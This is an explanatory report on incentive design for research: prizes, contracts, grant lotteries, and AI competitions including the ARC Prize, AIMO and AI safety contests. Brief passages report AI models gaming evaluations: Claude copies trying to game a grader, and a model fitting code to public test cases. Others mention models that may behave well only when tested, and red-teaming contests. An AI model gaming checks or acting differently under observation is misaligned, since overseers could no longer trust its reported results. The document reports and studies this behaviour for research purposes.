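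In their model, one firm puts effort into an innovation, and the buyer can verify the result's value but not the effort. Several firms, including the innovator, could carry out the project. If the buyer knows each firm's costs, it should reward the innovator only with cash and give the contract to the cheapest firm. But firms usually know their costs better than the buyer does, so whoever gets the contract makes some profit. The buyer can use that profit as an incentive by favouring the innovator for the contract when the innovation is valuable and another firm when it is not.

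The table rescales one of their examples, with two firms, so that values and costs run from zero to 100,000 dollars. It shows the highest cost at which each firm could get the contract.

| Value of the innovation | Innovator's limit | Other firm's limit | Cash prize as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $7,400 | $10,000 | No |
| $70,000 | $46,100 | $35,000 | No |
| $95,000 | $95,000 | $47,500 | Yes |

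If both firms are below their limits, the innovator in the middle row wins unless its cost is about a third higher than the other firm's. In the top row, it wins only if its cost is at least a quarter lower.

Slightly favouring the innovator when awarding the contract costs the buyer almost nothing, because it changes the outcome only when the two firms are almost equally good, yet it gives the innovator a reason to work harder. A cash prize costs the buyer a full dollar for every dollar of reward, so it is worth adding only for the most valuable innovations, once the buyer has used the contract as far as it usefully can. If several firms compete to innovate, the buyer should never split the cash prize.

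Some governments already do something similar. Chile and South Korea give bonus points in the follow-on tender to firms that propose a new project themselves. Che and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Bhattacharya of an American defence programme for small businesses. In that programme, more valuable innovations were more likely to lead to a follow-on contract, which always went to the original innovator. Che and colleagues present this as consistent with their theory but do not test the theory themselves.

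The US Air Force combined all three instruments in the 1970s. It paid two companies to build prototypes and held a flying competition between them, with the production contract as the main reward. Maurer and Scotchmer credit this process with the F-16 and F-18 fighters.

### Grant competitions are contests too

Researchers also compete for grants, and they cannot get back the time they spend on proposals. The funding agency uses the proposals only to decide whom to fund, whereas the sponsor of a research contest wants the entries themselves. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, adapt Moldovanu and Sela's contest model to calculate how much research is lost to writing proposals.

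Each scientist has an idea of a certain value, and a better idea is easier to turn into a strong proposal. Suppose ideas are worth between 25 and 100 points, with good ideas rarer than poor ones. The agency funds 15 per cent of scientists, and its panel ranks proposals without error. The weakest idea that wins is then worth 71 points. Scientists just below that level would gain by writing a stronger proposal if they could win with it cheaply, so the standard rises until a winning proposal costs the weakest winner all 71 points. Everyone with a better idea has to meet the same standard, though at a lower cost. Putting Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative numbers into their formulas for this case gives the following averages, in points per grant:

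| Share of scientists funded | Value of the research | Science lost to proposals | Gain | Gain if a grant also brings 25 points of career rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 66 | 38 | 28 | 9 |
| 15% | 81 | 63 | 18 | −4 |
| 1% | 95 | 90 | 5 | −19 |

As grants become scarcer, the funded projects get better, but the effort spent on proposals rises faster. Prestige and promotion make scientists put more work into proposals without changing who wins, so the programme can do more harm than good. Real panels make mistakes, which helps somewhat when few proposals can win, because scientists have less reason to polish proposals when judging is noisy.

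Gross and Bergstrom suggest a partial lottery, in which a panel decides which proposals are good enough and a random draw picks the winners from those. If 45 per cent of scientists qualify and a third of those get grants, qualifying is worth a third as much as a grant, so everyone puts a third as much effort into proposals. The gain per grant is then 28 points instead of 18, the same as if the agency could fund all 45 per cent, but the average funded project is worth 66 points instead of 81. New Zealand's Health Research Council and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation already used partial lotteries for some research in 2019.

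Gross and Bergstrom did not estimate their model from data, and they knew of no data comparing lotteries with ordinary competitions. The best support for the model comes from attempts to reduce paperwork. Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application form in 2014, and researchers then spent more time on applications. This fits the model, in which the value and number of grants determine how hard people compete, and the format of the proposal does not matter.

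### Is writing proposals a waste?

Myers (2024), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, questions whether proposal work is mostly wasted. He analysed survey forecasts by 2,640 professors at American universities of how they would spend their time over the next five years. They expected to spend about seven hours a week raising funds. Those who planned more fundraising did not plan significantly less research, once he allowed for the funding they expected and for other differences between them. By contrast, in his main estimates, 10 per cent more time on teaching, administration and other duties went with about 3 per cent less research.

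Only 3.3 per cent of the professors invited completed the survey, and their forecasts may be wrong. In some simpler versions of the analysis, an extra hour of fundraising was associated with about six minutes less research, while an extra hour of other duties was associated with 20 minutes less. The data suggest that fundraising takes less time from research than other duties do, though the loss may not be zero.

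Myers also cites a 2018 survey in which scientists said that 38 per cent of the time they spent on proposals contributed directly to their scholarship. Gross and Bergstrom had already assumed that scientists get back a third of the effort they put into proposals by sharpening their ideas. In their model this benefit does not change the amount of science lost, because scientists put more effort into their proposals until the net loss is the same as it would be without the benefit.

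Myers assumes instead that some of the benefit goes to other people and so does not affect how much scientists write. In his simplest model, ten equal scientists compete for a grant worth 100,000 dollars and together spend 90,000 dollars' worth of time on proposals, as in the ten-team raffle. The competition is then better than a random draw only if each dollar of that time is worth more than a dollar to others. That is possible, since discoveries often benefit society far more than the scientists who make them, but the survey did not measure it. Because the scientists are equal, the model also leaves out the main reason to hold a competition, which is to choose between them.

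### Funding people and tolerating failure

An agency can avoid most of the paperwork by funding scientists for their past work. Gross and Bergstrom see this as another remedy, since scientists would then compete by doing good research. They warn that it can favour those who already have money, shut out newcomers and encourage scientists to chase the agency's measure of success.

The best-known evidence on a scheme of this kind is a 2011 study by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, funds biologists for renewable five-year terms, lets them change direction and does not expect quick results. If it does not renew somebody's funding, it phases the money out. Grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, are usually shorter and tied to a particular project. The study compared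 73 scientists whom the Institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards, and gave more weight to those whose records were similar to the appointees'.

After their appointment, the Institute's scientists published 39 per cent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 per cent more papers in the most-cited 1 per cent. They also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than any of their earlier work. An increase in both very successful and unsuccessful papers is what one would expect if the scientists were taking more risks.

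The Institute chose these scientists because it expected great things of them, and it may have spotted talent that matching on past publications did not capture. It also gave them more money and prestige, so the study cannot show how much of the difference came from tolerating failure. All the scientists in the study were already outstanding, and the same freedom might do less for an average researcher.

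### Conditions that favour each instrument

| Instrument | Works well when | Works badly when |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | The sponsor can define success but does not know who will succeed, and teams can afford to fail | Teams have no money of their own, or far more of them enter than the sponsor needs |
| Grant for a project | The funder can pick good researchers and will deal with them again | Few applicants can win, or the funder cannot tell good researchers from bad |
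| Contract for a result | A court can verify the result and a good supplier is known | Nobody can specify the result in advance, or the supplier cannot bear the risk |
| Matched subsidy and a prize | Good teams can pay part of their costs, and the sponsor can check what they spend | Teams can easily inflate their costs |
| Prize and a follow-on contract | The innovation needs further work, and suppliers know their costs better than the buyer does | The winner would be much worse at the further work than others |
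| Partial lottery | Many proposals are good enough and the panel cannot rank them reliably | A few ideas are far better than the rest and the panel can recognise them |
| Long-term funding of people | Past work is a good guide to ability and the best projects are risky | The funder wants one particular result, or promising newcomers have no record |

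## AI competitions with cash prizes since 2024

Two recurring AI contests, the ARC Prize and the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) progress prizes, combine several of the payment schemes described so far. The ARC Prize is for programs that solve puzzles most people find easy, and the AIMO prizes are for programs that solve competition mathematics. Both contests run on Kaggle as shared tasks with hidden test data. They pay fixed sums for the best entries, offer a much larger sum for reaching a set score, and pay nothing to teams that keep their methods secret.

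### The ARC Prize

An ARC task shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the program has to apply that rule to a new grid. The 2024 contest used the original test, ARC-AGI-1, and the 2025 contest used a harder one, ARC-AGI-2. The 2026 edition added ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. The prize figures come from the organisers' pages, including ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* and *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

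| Edition and test | Money for top scores | Conditional prize | Best winning score | Conditional prize paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | $50,000, five places | $600,000 at 85% | 53.5% | No |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | $50,000, five places | $700,000 at 85% | 24.0% | No |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | $275,000, eight places | $150,000 at 85% | Results due 4 December 2026 | |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-3 | $75,000, five places, and $75,000 at two earlier dates | $700,000 at 100% | Results due 4 December 2026 | |

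The ARC Prize has separate prizes for papers. Entries run on Kaggle's computers without internet access, so they cannot call a model such as GPT or Claude. Each run can take up to 12 hours, according to an *ARC Prize 2025* overview. The 2025 winner, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, spent about 20 cents per task on computing.

The 2026 ARC Prize rules require teams to release their own code and methods for anyone to use before they receive their official private scores. An earlier version of this requirement applied in 2024, when a team called MindsAI scored 55.5 per cent, two percentage points more than the official winner, but received no prize because it chose not to publish.

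The paper *ARC-AGI-2* reports that every top team in 2024 used test-time adaptation, which means adjusting the program to each puzzle while solving it. NVIDIA's winning team also used it in 2025, with a small language model it had trained on artificial puzzles, and built on the published work of the 2024 winners.

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad

The trading firm XTX Markets funds the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) prizes. The progress prizes use 50 hidden problems, with a conditional prize for solving 47. The first competition ended in 2024. It had 16,104 registrants, but only 1,401 people took part, on 1,161 teams, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). Team Numina won 131,072 dollars by solving 29 problems. NVIDIA won the second in 2025 by solving 34, so neither team won the conditional prize.

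For the third contest, *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025), a forum post of 1 December 2025, lists a first prize of about $270,000 and a prize of $1,589,248 for solving 47 of the 50 problems. The leading entry had already solved 38. According to the post, the largest model that fits within the contest's limits is roughly the size of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

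A run took five hours in the second contest. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes colleagues in the United States submitting a model each evening and passing the results to colleagues in Europe and Armenia, who worked on the next version during their day. Both winners started from a model that anyone could download, trained it on worked solutions, and let it write and run code. They compared many attempts at each problem to choose an answer, then published what they had built.

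### Entry

The number of ARC Prize teams barely changed between the first two years, from 1,430 to 1,455, although the conditional prize rose by 100,000 dollars. The prizes for top scores stayed the same, so this fits the basic theory if teams ignored the conditional prize because nobody was close to its target. With only two years to compare, the steady turnout could also reflect a loyal following.

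The theory is much worse at predicting how hard teams work. The 50,000 dollars for top scores came to about 34 dollars per team in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 15,154 entries. If each had cost the 171 dollars that Lemus and Marshall estimated for a typical Kaggle submission, the teams would have spent about 2.6 million dollars, more than three times the top-score and conditional prizes combined. Many entries probably cost much less, but teams were surely competing for more than the cash. NVIDIA, for example, won 25,000 dollars, which is very little for a company of its size.

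For 32 of the people who finished in the top 100 of the first AIMO contest, it was their first Kaggle competition. A shortlist based on Kaggle ratings would have excluded them all.

### How the sponsor divided the money

ARC Prize changed its prize structure before the 2026 contest. It first planned to pay $425,000 for the best score on ARC-AGI-2, $50,000 for second place and $25,000 split among the next three. In the final version, first place pays $75,000 and the next seven places pay between $15,000 and $50,000. Judges also score write-ups from 0 to 5 on each of six criteria, and the best one wins another $275,000.

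The first version suits a sponsor that wants only the best possible program. But the organisers' first stated goal is to get more researchers exploring new ideas, and the flatter schedule suits that better. The write-up prize also pays for something the score cannot measure, much as the hospital could pay separately for reliability.

The 2025 results also support the change. The five winning scores were 24.0, 16.5, 12.6, 6.7 and 6.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize. One more percentage point would not have changed the order of the top three. It would have moved the fifth team past the fourth, but both places paid 5,000 dollars. When scores are this spread out, a large gap between first and second prize gives most teams little extra incentive. In the 2026 schedule, prizes for neighbouring places differ by at least 5,000 dollars down to seventh place.

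### Computing limits and copying

The computing limits are a partial handicap on rich teams. NVIDIA did its heavy computing, making artificial puzzles and training on them, before the 12 hours began. The hospital's cap had the same gap because it limited only the computing used for predictions. The cap still lets people with few resources compete. In 2026 Nicky Case and Nora Danger entered a program that contains no neural network and needs about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle.

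Case and Danger's entry shows the value of making winners publish. They report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that they combined their program with NVIDIA's published 2025 solution and scored 31.53 per cent on the Kaggle leaderboard. NVIDIA had won with 24 per cent, but on a different set of hidden puzzles, so some of the difference may come from the data.

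Copying reduces the variety of entries. ARC Prize pays the best teams at two dates during the ARC-AGI-3 contest, provided that they publish their code. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs came first in June 2026 with a program that plays by writing and running code. The second- and third-placed entries both started from the organisers' template, swapped in the same language model, Gemma-4-31B, and had it look at pictures of the game and choose the next moves. The third-placed entry also had code for comparing possible moves, but all of it was switched off in its best run. The three winning entries therefore used roughly two approaches. The organisers then advised newcomers to copy a template or a winning entry and improve on it.

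Tufa Labs' different approach earned more this time, winning 25,000 dollars against 12,500 for the two similar entries combined. In the first ARC contest, in 2020, the best entry solved 20 per cent of the tasks while all the entries together solved 49 per cent, which suggests how much variety can add. The test's designers instead concluded that too many tasks could be solved by brute-force search, and they removed such tasks from ARC-AGI-2.

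A payment for publishing early persuades only some teams, and those nearest to a breakthrough have the most reason not to publish. Suppose that the leader in June expects a 60 per cent chance of winning the 40,000-dollar prize for the best final score, and that publishing would cut this to 30 per cent. Publishing would reduce its expected winnings by 12,000 dollars but earn it a 25,000-dollar payment, so it should publish. If it also has some hope of a perfect score, and publishing would lower its chance at the 700,000-dollar prize by four percentage points, it would lose another 28,000 dollars in expected winnings and should not publish.

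### Why the large laboratories stay outside

By March 2026, according to The Decoder, AI systems outside the contest had effectively saturated both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from 3 September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. OpenAI has since released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model.

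None of these results could win the 700,000 dollars. To compete for it, OpenAI would have to put its model on Kaggle's computers, because entries cannot use the internet, and publish its methods before learning its private score. A model that customers pay to use is worth far more to its owner than the prize. The owner also gets most of the publicity without entering, because ARC Prize tests such models separately and publishes the results. Mathematics competitions have a similar split between private models and those eligible for prizes. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that they kept private, though OpenAI had not officially entered, according to GDN Online. XTX Markets reserves its largest AIMO prize, 5 million dollars, for a publicly shared model that reaches that standard.

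NVIDIA does enter, perhaps because it sells chips and gains when other people build on open models.

The contest's rules explain part of the gap between the two tracks, but the two groups also differ in budget and in the models they start from. Testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about 26,000 dollars. At 20 cents a task, NVIDIA's cost for ARC-AGI-2's 240 hidden tasks comes to about 48 dollars, though the two tests are too different for an exact comparison. The MindsAI case gives the best measure of the publication rule's effect, because both teams worked under the same limits. In that case, the sponsor gave up two points of accuracy.

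The software around a model also affects its score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' software and 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's, which kept the model's reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the difference to two settings. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer but rules out software built for the test. NVIDIA (2026) claims that its agent system raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30 to 100 per cent. Tufa Labs, working with a much smaller model, found that its hand-built tools made the results worse, and credited its progress mainly to better models. Changing the contest's software rules might therefore help entrants less than letting them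 use stronger models.

### AI agents as contestants

An AI agent can also do a contestant's work by writing programs, testing them and choosing what to submit. In 2024 OpenAI researchers tested this on 75 past Kaggle contests in the MLE-bench benchmark. Their best agent earned at least a bronze medal in about 17 per cent of them. In January 2026 the developers of another agent, ML-Master 2.0, reported medals in 56 per cent. People had already discussed solutions to these contests online, so the models may have seen them in training. The agents also faced old scores instead of rivals who could respond.

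AI agents already help people in live contests. Case and Danger say Claude helped with the code and research for their entry. Agents may also explain part of the rise in competition on Kaggle since ChatGPT, though Liu and colleagues' data cannot show how much.

Agents can easily copy each other. The software company Agno let agents play the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and read each other's notes. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 won every level. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42, above the human baseline of 95.4, after learning from manuals the GPT-5.6 agent had written. This is a vendor's account, and anyone can study the public games in advance, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on the hidden ones. But they show how quickly a published solution can close the gap between two entrants.

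### If an attempt costs a hundred times less

The rest of this section is a calculation that no contest has yet tested. In the earlier search contest without a limit on draws, the share of draws good enough to submit falls in proportion to the cost of a draw. Suppose agents cut that cost from $1,000 to $10, while the hospital still has ten teams and pays $100,000.

| | Draws at $1,000 | Draws at $10 |
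|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Top 10% | Top 0.1% |
| Draws per team | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total draws | 100 | 10,000 |
| Total cost | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Average best entry | Top 0.91% | Top 0.0091% |

The teams spend as much as before and make a hundred times more attempts. The hospital's gain depends on how much better the best ideas are than the rest. With the Pareto distributions used earlier, the best entry becomes about 1.6 times as valuable when the tail is light (t = 0.1) and about 63 times as valuable when it is heavy (t = 0.9).

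The formula assumes independent draws, but many agents run on the same few language models, so their attempts may be correlated. In the earlier example, luck has a standard deviation of two points of accuracy. The best of 100 independent attempts then beats the average by about 5.0 points, and the best of 10,000 by 7.7. If every pair of the 10,000 attempts has a correlation of 0.6, the best beats the average by only about 4.9 points, slightly less than with 100 independent attempts.

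More attempts also inflate the best score. In the earlier example of equally good entries with a true accuracy of 85 per cent, tested on 1,000 patients, the best of 100 would score about 87.8 per cent and the best of 10,000 about 89.4. With 10,000 entries, the hospital would need about 2,400 test patients to reduce the inflation to what it was with 100.

Cheaper attempts could also bring in more teams. If 1,000 teams enter instead of ten, each again makes ten draws, and the best entry is in the top 0.01 per cent, about the same as with ten teams. But the hospital now has 1,000 submissions to check, which takes about 25 working weeks at an hour each.

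Agents do not make the organiser's computing cheaper. If each of the 15,154 entries to the 2025 ARC Prize had cost 48 dollars to run, the total would have been about 730,000 dollars, and a hundred times as many entries would cost 73 million. Organisers would have to limit submissions, so teams would make most of their extra attempts on their own data. This approach works only if their own tests predict the hidden score. The entrant who came third in June 2026 said that his results on the public games did not reliably predict his leaderboard rank.

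## Prizes for AI safety research

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep AI systems doing what people intend, including systems that may become more capable than their supervisors. A computer program can rank entries by accuracy on a set of puzzles, but it can't easily rank ideas for controlling such a system. Sponsors have therefore tried most of the designs described so far, from essay prizes to scored challenges.

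### Essays and proposals judged by experts

The AI Alignment Prize opened in November 2017 and ran for four rounds. Anyone could submit writing on how to make AI systems pursue human aims, and three judges picked the winners. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, in *Announcement*, reported over 40 entries in the two-month first round. They had planned to pay 5,000 dollars but paid 15,000, divided among six winners. That is an average of less than 375 dollars per entry, so few people can have entered for the money alone.

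The first prize went to Scott Garrabrant for a classification of the ways a measure stops tracking its target once people optimise for it. He posted it shortly before the deadline, so the prize may have prompted him to finish. But he already worked full-time on such questions at a research institute and might have written it anyway.

Paul Christiano, one of the three judges, later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit unrelated to the ARC Prize. In early 2022 the Center offered prizes for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer. For example, an AI guarding a vault might notice that a thief has put a photograph in front of the camera. The owner sees only the camera's picture and would reward the AI for saying the vault is safe. The problem is to train the AI to report the theft.

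Contestants proposed training methods, and the judges tried to describe a situation in which each method would fail. The Center received 197 proposals, but the problem is still open. It paid 274,000 dollars in total, in 32 prizes of 5,000 to 20,000 dollars and 24 honourable mentions of 1,000 dollars each.

Judging by counterexample is easier to trust than a panel's general impression, because contestants and outsiders can check whether a counterexample defeats the method. It doesn't help judges choose among proposals that all have counterexamples. It is also slow, since reading 197 proposals at three hours each would take an expert about 15 working weeks.

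The Center seems to have offered these prizes more to attract attention than to get answers. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026), in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, call them "more pedagogical" than the Center's latest contest. Like the foundation in earlier sections, a sponsor with that aim benefits from every entrant who learns the subject.

*Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered 100,000 dollars in a similar format for work on two problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs elsewhere. The other was how to design an AI that lets people shut it down. The organisers accepted sharper definitions of the problems as well as solutions, and asked people who proposed solutions to explain how they might fail. They received 118 submissions and paid seven prizes of 5,000 to 16,000 dollars and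 five honourable mentions of 1,000 dollars. The Future Fund offered by far the largest judged prizes in the field, but its sponsor's bankruptcy ended them.

### Test data and searches for failures

The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 offered $250,000, including a grand prize of $100,000, for datasets of tasks on which larger language models do worse. Language models usually improve as they get larger, and exceptions might reveal a fault in how developers train the models. The organisers received over 80 submissions, judged none good enough for the grand prize or a second prize, and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each.

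Google researchers soon tested the 11 winning tasks on a larger model. Performance still fell steadily with model size on only four of them, while on six it fell and then rose. The datasets can still be used as tests, but most of the winning findings no longer held for the largest models.

The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition awarded $250,000 in 2025 for eight benchmarks that measure AI risks. Two of the winners, Cybench and AgentDojo, had appeared as research papers by August 2024, about half a year before entries closed. Researchers also gain citations when others adopt their benchmarks, so the prize may have rewarded some work that would have been done anyway.

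Companies also pay outsiders to find failures in their models. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 on Kaggle for new failures in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. Each team could report up to five, and a panel scored the reports on severity, novelty and how easily others could reproduce them, among other criteria. OpenAI promised to publish a report and a test set based on the confirmed findings.

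When a contest searches for failures in an AI model, the sponsor gains from every distinct failure found, not only from the best entry. Suppose a model has 100 failures, all equally easy to find, and each team finds five at random. Ten teams submit 50 reports and find about 40 different failures. Fifty teams submit 250 reports and find about 92, so nearly two-thirds of their reports are duplicates. Paying for novelty gives teams a reason to avoid the failures that others are likely to find.

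The security company Gray Swan runs red teaming contests continuously on its Arena. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the Arena reopened in October with a $300,000 competition sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. About 15,000 people have joined its online community. The best performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer, whom a shortlist of security experts would have missed.

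Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that the tasks now need more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do them, and that the community would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep it engaged. The new Arena adds beginners' challenges, certificates and a route into professional testing, which may matter more to some entrants than the cash. For sensitive work, Gray Swan runs private arenas where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. This helps keep dangerous information from spreading, but it also prevents outsiders from learning from the results.

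### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center's latest contest, announced in June 2026, comes closest to the ARC Prize in design. It concerns failures that testing might never reveal. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has about one chance in a thousand of catching it, and a capable model might recognise a test and behave well. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the Center's hope of estimating the rate of such failures from the network's structure, then training the model to lower it.

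The Center can't yet do this for trained models, so the contest uses small networks with random weights. In the warm-up round, a network took 256 random numbers and passed them through eight layers. Each layer multiplied the numbers by a table of weights W and replaced negative results with zero:

h⁽ˡ⁾ = max(W⁽ˡ⁾h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, 0)

Contestants write a program that reads a neural network's weights and estimates the average value of each number in its last layer over all possible random inputs. No formula gives these averages exactly, so the organisers run each network on a very large sample of inputs and treat the resulting averages as correct. Contestants worked out that the sample contains about a billion inputs.

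The obvious method is to do the same with fewer inputs. The scoring rule makes this unrewarding. AIcrowd, the platform that hosts the contest, multiplies each entry's mean squared error by the share of the computing budget it used, and the lowest score wins. Write V for the variance of a single run's output, c for the computing cost of a run and B for the budget. A sample of n runs has an expected squared error of V/n and uses a share cn/B of the budget, so its score is

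(V/n) × (cn/B) = Vc/B

The number of runs cancels out, so a contestant can improve only by getting more accuracy from each unit of computing. The multiplier has a floor so that an inaccurate program can't win by using very little computing. The floor is 0.5 in AIcrowd's overview and 0.1 in contestants' write-ups.

After the warm-up, the contest had two prize phases, worth 50,000 and 100,000 dollars. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), each phase allotted 80 per cent of its money to the three best scores and 20 per cent to the best algorithmic idea. Community prizes of 500 to 5,000 dollars were offered for useful feedback and shared write-ups.

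### Counting the cost

Contestants' programs do their arithmetic through flopscope, which counts operations so that faster hardware gives no advantage. Hilton and colleagues warned at the start that the counter was "definitely hackable" and made contestants responsible for not exploiting it. The warning clarifies what will count as cheating for honest contestants, but it also alerts others that cheating is possible.

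A contestant who finds an error in the counter can report it and hope for a community prize of at most 5,000 dollars, or exploit it to compete for the 50,000-dollar first prize in Phase 2. Exploiting it pays better if nobody notices and it raises the chance of coming first by more than ten percentage points, so the organisers need a good chance of noticing. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), winners must release their code under an open-source licence, so rivals can inspect it.

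Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge allowed contestants to do arithmetic outside the operation counter and measured it by the time it took, but Phase 2 banned it. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) describes automatic checks on every submission, followed by a check with AI agents and then human review of anything unresolved. Contestants also reported errors in how the counter weighted operations, and the organisers promised to correct the counter and rescore the affected entries.

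### What the ranking rewarded

The Center wants methods that work from the weights without sampling, and Hilton and colleagues strongly expected such methods to be the best possible. The leading methods in Phase 1, which used 32-layer networks, were mostly variations on sampling. The Center's own approach worked well on shallow networks, but one contestant found that its gain fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32, according to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of published methods.

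The organisers then made the Phase 2 networks four times wider and half as deep, to make their preferred methods more competitive. Having two phases let them correct the measure after seeing which methods scored well, although contestants who had tuned a sampling method to the old networks lost some of that work. There is a little evidence that the change helped. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a one-person entry that ranked about tenth in Phase 2 with a method from the family the Center prefers.

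The prize for an algorithmic idea is meant to reward ideas that score slightly worse but teach more, which changing the networks does not do. Under the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), the Center will choose, at its own discretion, the method that most improves its understanding of the problem. It plans to start with the highest-scoring entries and look for new ideas that raised the score. This saves reading time, but the judges may never see an excellent idea that doesn't yet score well.

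Small differences in score can also be misleading. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner (2026) noticed an entry whose computing use varied across the 50 public test networks but was identical across the 50 private ones, which suggested it had been fitted to the public set. The organisers replied that only a rerun on newly generated networks would decide the prizes.

### Language models as contestants

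The Center encourages contestants to use language models, and one of its aims was to see how far the models could get on a problem with a clear score. Contestants may have a model write everything, provided they say so. One contestant wrote that models had done almost all the work on his entry. When his score suddenly improved, he had a second model check the program, and it found that the first model had fitted the program to the published test cases.

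A sponsor with a reliable score can also skip the contest and run AI models on the problem itself. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine copies of Claude worked on how a weak model can teach a stronger one. Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent of the stronger model's potential in seven days. The copies reached 97 per cent in five more days for about 18,000 dollars, though they repeatedly tried to game the evaluation. The best method gave no significant improvement on one of Anthropic's production models.

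In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception, that public benchmarks already measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had at most eight hours each, and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. If a sponsor can state a problem this precisely, paying for agents may be cheaper than offering a $100,000 prize. A contest can still bring in ideas that the sponsor's own agents would not try.

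### Secrecy and repeated work

The census lists several cases of duplicated work in Phase 1. Five participants or teams independently measured the same limit of one family of methods, and two teams built the same set of 66,048 carefully chosen inputs. One of those two teams scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling (skye_nygaard, 2026, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*). However, one contestant shared datasets publicly during the contest, and at least three teams used them.

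The leaders had published nothing as of mid-August. Their errors were roughly a hundred times smaller than the best in any published write-up. They may have found a much better method or fitted their entries to the public networks, and the rerun should settle which.

As in the ARC Prize, the teams closest to winning had the most reason not to publish between the phases. If publishing cut a team's chance of the 50,000-dollar first prize in Phase 2 by ten percentage points, its expected loss would be 5,000 dollars, as much as the largest community prize pays. The prize for an algorithmic idea doesn't change this, because teams can send their write-ups to the organisers privately. 504aldo published a full method and 25 failed ideas before the deadline because the team did not expect to catch the leaders.

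### Results so far

AIcrowd was still rerunning the Phase 1 entries when Phase 2 began. The closing date for Phase 2 moved from 19 September to 17 October, and according to a contestant, the announcement of winners moved to 15 November. The contest's effect on the Center's research is uncertain until the rerun scores and the winning code are public.

The Center has meanwhile made progress outside the contest. It assumes in its research that some method based on a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. It had also conjectured that such a method could always do better by a modest factor. On 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this stronger conjecture holds in several cases but not in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample in a collaboration with the Center. The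 counterexample does not refute the weaker claim, which motivates the contest.

### Rewards for past work, and grants

A retroactive prize rewards work already done. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised at least $100,000 for excellent work done in 2026 on corrigibility, which roughly means an AI's willingness to let people correct or stop it. The fund planned to pay $40,000 at the end of September and at least $60,000 in mid-December. Researchers don't apply; the manager looks for good work on research forums and preprint sites, and welcomes suggestions.

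Entering costs nothing, and the prize gives researchers a reason to publish early and clearly, but it gives them little incentive to do new research. To a researcher who sees a 20 per cent chance of winning, a 15,000-dollar award is worth 3,000 dollars, which wouldn't pay for a month's work. The prize might still lead a salaried researcher to choose one topic over another, but it can't have influenced work done before it was announced.

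The same fund also gives grants, because people who need a salary can't wait for an award. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, the fund's only manager says he planned to give between $50,000 and $150,000 in one round and had never made grants before. *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* says that many recipients are new to the field and may produce little of importance, but that bringing in outsiders is one of the fund's main aims. A prize for finished work would have gone mostly to established researchers.

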